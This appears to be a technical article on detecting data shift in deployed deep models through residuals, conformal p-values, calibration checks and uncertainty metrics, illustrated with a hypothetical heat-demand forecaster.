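# Monitoring deep models for data shift through residuals, epistemic scores and uncertainty metrics

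## Data shift, model uncertainty and delayed labels

Model monitoring means checking that a machine-learning model still performs acceptably after deployment. Engineers fit and test a model on past data, then usually leave it unchanged while its inputs keep changing. For example, a hospital admits different patients, customers change their habits, or a sensor starts to read two degrees high. A deep neural network returns a prediction for any input of the right shape, and it is hard to tell from the prediction alone whether it is a bad one.

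*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predict death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year while their performance gradually declined. The practical question for monitoring is whether any measurable signal changes before errors increase, or only after they are recorded.

### Kinds of shift

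Data shift is any change between the data on which engineers trained and calibrated a model and the data it now receives. Write X for the input and Y for the outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label. The data follow a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies data shift in the usual way, by which distribution changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the medical example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In an outbreak, for example, more people have the disease, but sick patients look the same as before. Under concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, as when new clinical guidelines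 assign a different diagnosis to the same patient features.

Concept drift here means any change in the relation between input and outcome, whether or not the inputs also change. Textbook definitions often require P(X) to stay fixed, which is too strict for monitoring. Under the broader definition, label shift is generally a special case of concept drift. By Bayes' rule, for example, a patient with the same cough is more likely to have the disease during an outbreak. Real changes also mix the types of shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

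Data shift may also come from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such faults from changes in the population. Both can produce the same shift in the data, but repairing the pipeline removes the shift only if a pipeline fault caused it.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

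Most shifts do not deserve an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas draw the line with the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, where the loss is whatever penalty the user has chosen for a wrong prediction. A shift is harmful if

risk on new data > risk on original data + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user states in advance, for example a ten-point drop in accuracy. Everything below that line is harmless, however large the change in the data.

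One of their illustrations shows that a large shift can be harmless. Two classes form round clusters in the plane, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the right-hand class falls from 70% to 30%. A test for shift would detect this change at once, but a classifier that splits the plane midway between the clusters misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error stays at about 2.3%. A small shift, however, can seriously harm performance if it occurs in a region where the model is poor. Detecting a shift therefore does not show how it affects the model, and Leest and colleagues start from this difficulty.

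### A running example: heat demand

A hypothetical company that supplies hot water to a city's buildings uses a neural network to forecast hourly heat demand one day ahead. The inputs are the weather forecast, the hour and the day of the week. For each hour, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean, say 40 MW, and a standard deviation of 1 MW. The central 90% of that distribution runs from about 38.4 to 41.6 MW.

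A January colder than any in the training data is a covariate shift if buildings still respond to cold as they did before. If the city insulates several thousand flats, so that an hour that used to need 40 MW now needs 37, that is concept drift, and it does not show up in the weather data. A run of mild days like many in the training data also shifts the inputs but does no harm.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

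A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself. For example, the number of people who shower varies from morning to morning, and no amount of data on temperature and time of day will predict how many will. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. If the training data include only four hours below −15 °C, the network has little basis for a forecast at −18 °C, and more such hours would help. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the common view that the two add up to the total predictive uncertainty.

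The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the engineers measure. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds jointly, notes that additional input features can reduce noise that looked irreducible. For example, if wind speed is missing from the inputs, its effect on demand is noise, but the model can learn part of that effect if the engineers add a wind sensor.

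In the heat example, the 1 MW describes only noise. The network learned this value from its errors on familiar days and still outputs it at −18 °C. An epistemic score requires a separate method, often training several networks on the same data and measuring how much their forecasts disagree.

Researchers do not agree on what an epistemic score should measure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the conflict with a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one giving "yes" a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. A third school measures how far the input lies from the training data, so its answer depends on the data. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also poorly separated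 in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. A rise in the "epistemic" number is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the model lacks data.

### What calibration means

A forecast with a stated uncertainty is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the forecast implies. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and about 80 should be correct. Similarly, a 90% interval should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, but Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that intervals from approximate or misspecified models often don't.

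Suppose the standard deviation of the heat network's errors grows to 2 MW, while the network still predicts a standard deviation of 1 MW. Its 90% interval then contains only about 59% of the outcomes. The network is over-confident because its predicted uncertainty is too small for its errors. If the standard deviation of the errors fell to 0.5 MW instead, the same interval would contain nearly every outcome, and the network would be under-confident.

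Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so one hour outside a 90% interval doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since one hour in ten should fall outside. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A forecaster who predicted the whole year's distribution of demand for every hour would be well calibrated but of almost no use to the plant.

The strongest form of calibration, which Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) call auto-calibration in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, requires the outcomes that follow any given forecast to have exactly the distribution it predicts. This is hard to check outside yes-or-no problems, so practitioners check weaker properties, which a poor forecast can satisfy. Resin and colleagues give an example with three classes, where the forecast probabilities are always 40%, 30% and 30% but the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast passes a test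 of only its most likely class, because that class does occur 40% of the time, even though the second class is more common.

Data shift can worsen calibration while leaving other measures of performance intact. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. A doctor who used those probabilities to treat everyone above a fixed risk would have treated the wrong number of people.

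### Exchangeability

Some methods guarantee that their intervals have the right coverage. The best-known family is conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors. Its guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally explains this as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

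In the heat example, if the hourly forecast errors are exchangeable, their order carries no information. After the insulation campaign, the order is informative because the large over-forecasts are concentrated at the end. Evidence against exchangeability is therefore a possible sign of data shift, but an imperfect one for hourly data, because errors can also cluster during normal operation. For example, a cold front that the weather service missed will cause errors in several consecutive forecasts.

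### Why labels arrive late

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. Insurance outcomes take months to years, and some clinical outcomes take years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval a blind period and adds that regulated firms also need time to validate software changes, so the gap between suspecting and confirming a problem can exceed six months. Some labels never arrive unless someone pays for them, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, observe that labels from deployed models are often scarce and costly. Forecasting always involves a delay, because a forecast made one day ahead has no label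 for at least a day.

The monitoring signals therefore divide by whether they need the label.

| Signal | What it measures | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | Outcome minus prediction | Yes |
| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes inside the stated intervals | Yes |
| Calibration error | Gap between stated and observed frequencies | Yes |
| Predictive likelihood | Probability or density given to the outcome that occurred | Yes |
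| Predictive entropy | Spread of the predicted distribution | No |
| Epistemic score | Uncertainty from limited knowledge, often as disagreement among models | No |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) score | How unlike the training data an input is | No |

The label-free signals are available at the moment of prediction, and for that they pay a price. Each is a function of the input and of models whose weights are fixed. If the inputs keep the same distribution, so does every such signal, whatever has happened to the outcomes. After the insulation campaign the heat network receives the same weather and outputs the same 40 MW and the same 1 MW, and several networks in place of one would disagree exactly as much as before. Only the meter shows 37. (Had the engineers included yesterday's demand among the inputs, the change would reach the inputs a day late, by way of the labels.)

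Solozobov tested this on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions, injecting artificial drift and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate and mixed drift in every monitoring window. It missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, as the argument above implies it would on any dataset. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about other systems, since it comes from one dataset with artificial drift.

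An early warning from an OOD score may come before the labels but not before the errors. When a cold spell sets in overnight, for example, the score can rise in the same hour as the first bad forecast, a day before the labels arrive. The score can warn of errors before they occur only if the shift builds up gradually or shows in the inputs before it reduces accuracy.

### Three words with two meanings

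"Likelihood" can mean the probability or density that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Calculating this predictive likelihood requires the label, and people usually report it as negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. "Likelihood" can also mean the density that a separate model of the inputs assigns to an input. We call this input likelihood, and calculating it doesn't require a label.

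Here, "entropy" alone means predictive entropy, the spread of the predicted distribution for one input. The heat network's entropy depends only on its standard deviation, so it stays constant while the standard deviation is 1 MW. Cross-entropy is a different quantity. It is the deep-learning term for negative log-likelihood, as Guo and colleagues note, so computing it requires the label. A dashboard plot titled only "entropy" may show either quantity.

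"Coverage" here always means interval coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals or sets. In work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, it means the share of inputs the model answers.

### From signal to alarm to response

A monitoring system computes one or more scores for each prediction or batch and compares recent scores with those from a reference window, a block of data from normal operation. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to account for repeated testing, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate will soon raise a false alarm if it runs every hour.

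False alarms cost money because they trigger responses that cost money. Zhang and colleagues want to limit the probability of a false alarm because the response they have in mind is retraining or replacing the model. Cheaper responses exist. The heat company might repair a broken temperature feed, recalibrate by widening the stated 1 MW without changing the weights, or hand the coldest hours to a human planner until more data arrive. Re-learning, which means updating the weights on newer data, suits the insulated flats, where the old relation between weather and demand no longer holds. But it needs labels from after the change, and there are none on the first morning.

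## Residuals and non-conformity scores

When the meter reading for an hour arrives, the heat company can compare it with the forecast. The simplest comparison is the residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction. If the model forecast 40 MW and the newly insulated buildings used 37 MW, the residual is −3 MW. A non-conformity score is a more general measure of how badly an outcome fits the prediction, and engineers can choose one that responds to the kind of failure that would be most damaging to them.

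### Scores for a single outcome

Let y be the outcome and μ the predicted mean. The signed residual, y − μ, averages about zero while the network is unbiased. If a network that forecasts power has a lasting average residual of −3 MW, its forecasts are too high by 3 MW on average. This average stays near zero if errors grow equally in both directions. The absolute residual, |y − μ|, rises in that case, but it doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, and it responds only weakly to a small bias.

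Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW and the network starts to forecast 0.5 MW too low. The mean signed residual rises from 0 to 0.5 MW, half the standard deviation of the signed residuals. The mean absolute residual rises from about 0.80 to 0.90 MW, only a sixth of the standard deviation of the absolute residuals, so it takes many more hours of data to distinguish this change from chance.

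Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, compared signed and absolute residuals on wine-quality data. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, computed reference scores on another 1,000, and then switched to red wines. With a small neural network, the median alarm came at the 55th red wine for signed residuals and at the 88th for absolute ones. With a random forest, the medians were 70 and 222. Their alarm method detects scores that collect at one end of the ranking, so the result suggests that the switch shifted the errors mostly in one direction. If the errors had grown symmetrically, absolute residuals would have raised the alarm sooner.

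Neither score uses the stated uncertainty. The normalised residual does:

z = (y − μ) / σ

*Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses the standardized residual z to check a deep forecaster with Gaussian outputs. If the forecast distributions are right, z has mean 0 and variance 1 at every forecast step. A variance above 1 means the forecaster is over-confident, and a variance below 1 means it is under-confident.

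Some networks output quantiles instead of a mean and a standard deviation. For a 90% interval, the lower quantile q_lo should have 5% of outcomes below it and the upper quantile q_hi should have 5% above it. The score from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), or CQR, is

s = max(q_lo − y, y − q_hi)

The non-conformity score for a prediction interval is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, with a negative sign if the outcome lies inside. For an interval from 38.4 to 41.6 MW, an outcome of 37 MW has a score of 1.4 and an outcome of 41 MW has a score of −0.6. With 90% intervals, about 10% of scores should be above zero. A larger share means the intervals are too narrow, and a smaller share means they are too wide.

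A classifier predicts a class rather than a quantity in megawatts, so its usual score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the class that occurred. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a related score, one minus that probability, and shows that it would be optimal if the probabilities were the true ones. Both scores put outcomes in the same order, so conformal methods, which use only ranks, give the same result with either.

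The average log score rises when a classifier becomes over-confident, but also when its inputs become harder. If a two-class model stays calibrated while its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.6, its average score still rises from 0.20 to 0.67.

| Score | Bias | Larger errors | Wrong stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual | Yes, with its direction | Only in the spread of the scores | No |
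| Absolute residual | Weakly, without direction | Yes | No |
| Normalised residual | Yes, relative to σ | Only if σ does not grow as fast | Yes |
| CQR score | Without direction | Only if the interval does not widen as fast | Yes |
| Minus log probability | Without direction | Yes | Yes, but mixed with harder inputs |

### When wider uncertainty hides a shift

Dividing a 3 MW residual by the network's predicted standard deviation gives a normalised value of 3 if that deviation is 1 MW, but only 1 if it is 3 MW. If a model's predicted uncertainty widens on unfamiliar inputs, its errors can therefore triple while its normalised residuals look the same. The predicted uncertainty is still correct, but operators have to schedule the plant's boilers with much worse forecasts.

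The CQR score has the same weakness. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) shows that the lowest possible score is minus half the interval's width, so wider intervals allow lower scores. If the interval in the example triples in width, to 35.2–44.8 MW, the score for an outcome of 37 MW falls from 1.4 to −1.8.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including inputs beyond the training range. In an extreme case, Gaussian processes, statistical models whose estimated uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data, reached full coverage on the inputs beyond that range by producing intervals twice as wide as the target's entire range. With intervals this wide, every outcome would have an unremarkable normalised score, and the intervals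 would be useless for planning.

Raw residuals can also miss a problem that normalised ones reveal. If the standard deviation of the network's errors stays at 1 MW but its predicted standard deviation falls from 1 MW to 0.5 MW, the spread of the normalised residuals doubles while the spread of the raw ones doesn't change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) makes this objection to monitors that track only error rates or mean residuals.

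Engineers therefore need to monitor both raw and normalised residuals. If only the raw residuals grow, accuracy has fallen but the predicted uncertainty has risen to match. If only the normalised residuals grow, the predicted uncertainty is wrong and recalibration may be enough. After the insulation campaign both grow, because the network's error is 3 MW while its predicted uncertainty is still 1 MW.

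### Split conformal prediction

A score of 1.7 MW means little until one knows how often such scores occur in normal operation. Split conformal prediction answers this by reserving some labelled data for calibration. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the data from normal operation into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model on the training set only.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration outcomes.
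4. For intervals that should miss a share α of outcomes, sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new input, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the scores are absolute residuals and the threshold is 1.7 MW, a forecast of 40 MW gets an interval from 38.3 to 41.7 MW. With normalised residuals, the interval's half-width is the threshold times σ, so the width can vary from hour to hour.

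With the CQR score, the procedure moves both ends of the network's predicted interval by the threshold. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a positive threshold widens the interval and a negative one narrows it. Some versions only allow widening. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which applies the method to neural models of materials, sets the score of every outcome inside the interval to zero, so calibration can never narrow the interval.

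The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new score and the 99 calibration scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score with probability at least 90%. The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of its errors. But the 90% is an average over all hours, and coverage may be much lower in the coldest hours.

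Step 1 needs care with time series, because the usual random split ignores the dependence between neighbouring observations. In *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, Wang and Hyndman (2024) instead calibrate on the period after the training period and roll both periods forward as new data arrive.

### The conformal p-value

Monitoring uses the same calibration scores in the other direction. Instead of asking which outcomes would be normal, it asks how unusual the actual outcome was. The conformal p-value is

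p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, where the added 1s count the new score itself. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) states that, under exchangeability, the probability that p is at or below any level t is at most t. A rule that flags an hour when p ≤ 0.10 therefore flags at most 10% of normal hours on average. The rule flags exactly those hours whose outcome falls outside the 90% conformal interval.

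With n calibration scores, the p-value is never smaller than 1/(n + 1). If n is 99, errors of 3 MW and 30 MW both get p = 0.01 if they exceed every calibration score. A monitor that must react to the size of an error should therefore keep the raw score as well.

The direction of the score also matters. If the score is the signed residual, demand far above the forecast gives a small p-value, but demand far below it, as in the insulated flats, gives a p-value close to 1. A rule that flags only small p-values would miss the flats. Wang and Hyndman avoid this problem in their intervals by calibrating the signed error and its negative separately, one for each tail.

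Engineers must also decide whether new scores join the reference set. Vovk and colleagues rank each score among all those so far, including the new one, and break ties at random. Under exchangeability, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After a shift, however, the reference set fills with shifted data. In one of their runs with absolute residuals, the evidence against exchangeability stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, because scores for red wine no longer looked unusual. A fixed reference window avoids this, but even harmless seasonal changes eventually look unusual against it.

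### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the predicted cumulative probability at the outcome. For a network with Gaussian outputs,

U = Φ((y − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An outcome equal to the predicted mean gives 0.5. An outcome of 37 MW, with a forecast of 40 and a stated standard deviation of 1, gives about 0.001. If the forecast distributions are correct, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the shape of their histogram indicates what is wrong when they aren't.

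The PIT preserves the sign of the error and works for any continuous forecast distribution, including skewed ones. But like the normalised residual, it depends on the stated uncertainty. With a stated uncertainty of 3 MW, the outcome of 37 MW has a PIT of 0.16, which is not unusual.

The PIT and the conformal p-value are easy to confuse because both should be uniform. The PIT compares an outcome with the model's forecast, whereas the p-value compares a score with earlier scores. If the heat network has always predicted errors of 1 MW when they were actually 2 MW, too many PIT values have been close to 0 and 1 from the start. Its conformal p-values are still uniform because the errors in the calibration set were equally large. The p-value can therefore detect a change, but not poor calibration that was present from the start.

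### Why forecast residuals are correlated in time

Hourly residuals cluster even in normal operation, as in the earlier example of the missed cold front. A run of large residuals is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting shift than the same number spread over a year.

Forecasting several steps ahead adds correlation between forecast errors that even a perfect model could not avoid. With hourly data, a forecast issued 24 hours ahead misses every surprise in those 24 hours, and the forecast issued one hour later misses 23 of the same surprises, so their errors are correlated. For processes that depend on their own past, Wang and Hyndman show that the errors of the best possible h-step forecast approximately follow a moving average of order h − 1. Each error combines the latest surprise with the h − 1 before it, so the correlation disappears only between forecasts at least h steps apart. *conformalForecast*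 (2026), which describes an R package with their method, notes that modelling this pattern is meant to narrow intervals rather than strengthen the coverage guarantee.

Consecutive scores overlap most when each one covers a whole forecast path. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 96-step forecasts issued at every step, so consecutive labels share 95 of their 96 entries. In a simulation with independent noise and a correct scoring model, the paper shows that the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbouring scores and 0.5 at 48 steps. By this formula, an average of 960 consecutive scores is about as variable as an average of 10 independent ones. Reusing labels this way raised the number of simulated runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59.

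A monitor could use only forecasts issued 96 steps apart, which share no labels, but with hourly data it would then get only one score every four days.

Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, so engineers should compare a 24-hour residual with earlier 24-hour residuals, not with one-hour ones. Labels also arrive sooner at shorter horizons. If the heat company also issued one-hour forecasts, engineers could see the effect of the insulation in those residuals before they could check the day-ahead forecasts for that evening. This is one of the few ways residuals can give advance warning, and it works only if the same change affects both horizons.

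### Residual monitoring in practice

*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, uses residuals in two of its four detectors. One applies a threshold to the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared residual. The other is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, trained here on residuals from stable periods. Such a network can respond to a change in the pattern of errors even if their average size stays the same.

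The system reports drift when at least three detectors agree. It found 98% of drifts, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. These results are for the combined system, which also tests the inputs, so they don't show how well residuals would do alone. According to the paper, the RMSE detector may miss gradual shifts and errors that offset each other.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) find the same trade-off more generally in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, a review of computer models kept in sync with a physical system. They report that error-based monitoring is simple and needs little computation but often detects shift late, because errors may grow only after the data have changed. They add that frequent checks react to passing noise, while averages over long batches can hide the first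 signs of a lasting change.

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, much the same team (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tried an alternative on a simulated metal-printing process whose material properties changed gradually. They monitor a deep network that predicts several quantiles at once. A single outcome gives no separate true value for each quantile, and one error figure can hide changes in individual outputs, so they track the gradient of the prediction loss, which shows how each new outcome would change the network's weights.

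For a linear model with squared error, the gradient is proportional to the residual multiplied by the input, so it can reveal errors that cancel out in the average residual. If the heat forecasts became too low on cold days and too high on mild ones, the residuals could average zero while their product with temperature did not. In the printing simulation, predictions and control improved compared with the baselines, but the experiment combined the gradient monitor with a method for updating the network and a check on each update, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor alone.

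When a model keeps updating, its residuals also stop showing a shift once it has adapted. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) plots the residuals of a continuously updated forecaster of US unemployment from 2000 to May 2025. The residuals rise from 2008, when the forecasts were too low, and then return towards zero as the model adapts. The jump in unemployment from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% appears as clear outliers.

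Han and colleagues compared an updating layer with the frozen deep forecaster beneath it. The layer adapted to a sustained change within one forecast horizon. After that, its residuals no longer showed the change, but the frozen model's residuals stayed high. A company that updates its forecaster every day can still detect such changes by running an unchanged copy alongside it and monitoring the copy's residuals.

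## Coverage, calibration error, likelihood and entropy

A single residual can't show whether a model is calibrated, so engineers average over a window, such as the last 100 hours with meter readings. To compare the usual averages, suppose the heat network keeps predicting a standard deviation of 1 MW while the true standard deviation of its errors grows to 1.5 MW (over-confidence) or shrinks to 0.6 MW (under-confidence). In both cases the errors are Gaussian with mean zero.

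### Interval coverage and width

For n hours with intervals from l to u,

coverage = (number of hours with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n

mean width = average of (u − l)

Coverage below the nominal level indicates over-confidence, and coverage above it indicates under-confidence. The network's 90% interval extends 1.645 MW on either side of the forecast. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 MW, this half-width equals 1.10 standard deviations, and coverage falls to about 73%. When the standard deviation is 0.6 MW, the half-width equals 2.74 standard deviations, and coverage rises to about 99.4%.

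Low coverage doesn't show why outcomes fall outside the intervals. If the errors kept their standard deviation of 1 MW but averaged 1.03 MW instead of zero, coverage would also be 73%. Wider intervals would suit errors that have become more spread out, but a shift in the average error calls for correcting the predicted mean.

Papers often call coverage the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), but not all compute it the same way. Lawal and colleagues define it as the share of outcomes inside the interval. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) divides that share by the nominal level, so the ideal value is 1. A 90% interval that contains 81% of outcomes has a PICP of 0.81 by the first definition and 0.90 by the second.

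Coverage should be reported with interval width, because an infinitely wide interval covers every outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecast distributions should be as concentrated, or sharp, as possible subject to calibration. They compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a US wind farm. The simplest method added its own recent errors to the latest reading. Its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes and had an average width of 7.51 m/s. A method that also used readings from nearby towers covered 88.4%, with an average width of 5.31 m/s. The simplest method's coverage was slightly closer to 90%, but its intervals were about 40% wider.

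The third method, an autoregressive model, would have passed a check at the 90% level, where its intervals covered 90.4%. But its 50% intervals were too wide, covering 55.6%. Engineers can catch such errors by checking several levels. Bench and colleagues do so with a coverage calibration error, which averages the squared gap between nominal and observed coverage over many levels.

### The Winkler score

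The Winkler score, or interval score, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes,

W = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better, and with α = 0.1, each megawatt outside the interval adds 20. The heat network's interval is 3.29 MW wide, so the score is 3.29 for any outcome inside it. An outcome of 37 MW lies 1.355 MW below the lower end, so the score is 3.29 + 27.1 = 30.4.

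The network's average score is 4.13 while it is calibrated. The score rises to 7.43 when the errors grow to 1.5 MW and falls to 3.31 when they shrink to 0.6 MW. The under-confident network looks better than the calibrated one, but a network that correctly predicted 0.6 MW would score 2.48.

The Winkler score can improve when the data shift, even though it is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome comes. This property concerns different forecasts of the same outcomes. In monitoring, the forecasts stay the same and the outcomes change, so the score can improve because the outcomes have become easier to predict.

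A good Winkler score doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, a tree-based method called NGBoost had the best average rank under mild shift, although its 95% intervals covered only 81% of outcomes. Its intervals were narrow enough to make up for the misses. (The differences in rank between methods were small enough to be chance.)

### Negative log-likelihood and predictive entropy

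For a Gaussian forecast, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an outcome is

NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

With natural logarithms, NLL is measured in nats. The heat network's average NLL is 1.42 nats while it is calibrated and rises by 0.625 nats to 2.04 when the errors grow to 1.5 MW. Part of that rise occurs because the outcomes are harder to predict. Even a network that correctly predicted the 1.5 MW error size would average 1.82 nats, so recalibration could remove only 0.22 of the 0.625 nats.

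When the errors shrink to 0.6 MW, average NLL falls by 0.32 nats to 1.10, even though calibration worsens. An alarm that responds only to rising NLL will miss under-confidence.

Mean predictive entropy makes the direction visible. The entropy of a Gaussian forecast is

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

which is 1.42 nats for σ = 1 MW, whatever happens to the errors. If a forecast distribution is correct, its expected NLL equals its entropy. The difference between them is therefore a signed check of calibration. For each Gaussian forecast it equals (z² − 1)/2, where z is the normalised residual. A positive average indicates over-confidence or bias, and a negative one indicates under-confidence. An average of zero is weaker evidence, because over-confident hours can cancel under-confident ones.

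| Average for the heat network | Error spread 1 MW (calibrated) | 1.5 MW (over-confident) | 0.6 MW (under-confident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% interval | 90% | 73% | 99.4% |
| Interval width, MW | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Winkler score, MW | 4.13 | 7.43 | 3.31 |
| NLL, nats | 1.42 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| Predictive entropy, nats | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| NLL minus entropy, nats | 0 | +0.625 | −0.32 |

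Width and entropy stay constant in the table because both depend only on the forecast.

NLL is also sensitive to single outliers because it squares the error. One error of 10 MW, perhaps from a broken meter, adds 50 nats to the total. This raises the average over 100 hours by 0.5, almost as much as the lasting change to 1.5 MW does. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a more robust alternative. It integrates the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and has the same unit as the outcome. For large errors, CRPS grows in proportion to the error, so the same 10 MW error raises the 100-hour average by only about 0.09 MW, from a normal level of 0.56 MW.

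### Reading the PIT histogram

PIT values are uniform if the forecast distributions are correct, so their histogram should be flat apart from sampling noise. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate and describe what each departure from flatness usually means.

A U-shaped histogram often means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in their tails. With 20 bins, each should hold 5% of the values. When the heat network's errors grow to 1.5 MW, the first and last bins hold about 13.6% each.

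A hump in the middle means the forecast distributions are too wide. With errors of 0.6 MW, the two outermost bins hold about 0.3% each, and the two central bins together hold 16.6% instead of 10%. The histogram for the autoregressive wind forecasts had this shape.

A sloped histogram indicates bias. If the network forecasts too much heat, outcomes fall low in their predicted distributions and the histogram is highest on the left; it is highest on the right if the network forecasts too little. The histogram's shape therefore separates the two explanations of 73% coverage, because the larger spread produces a U and the 1.03 MW bias produces a slope.

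The histogram also shows the coverage of the central intervals. With 20 bins, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% interval, and the share in the middle 10 is the coverage of the 50% interval.

Small departures from uniformity are hard to see in a histogram of PIT values. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) gives an example with 250 outcomes that have a spread of 1.25, while the forecast has a spread of 1. The histogram is U-shaped, but only some of its bins fall outside the 95% band expected from chance. The pattern is clearer in a plot of the difference between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a uniform variable.

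When the outcome is a count, such as the number of burst pipes in a day, PIT values cluster even if the forecasts are perfect. Resin and colleagues describe the standard correction, which draws the PIT value at random between the cumulative probabilities just below the outcome and at the outcome.

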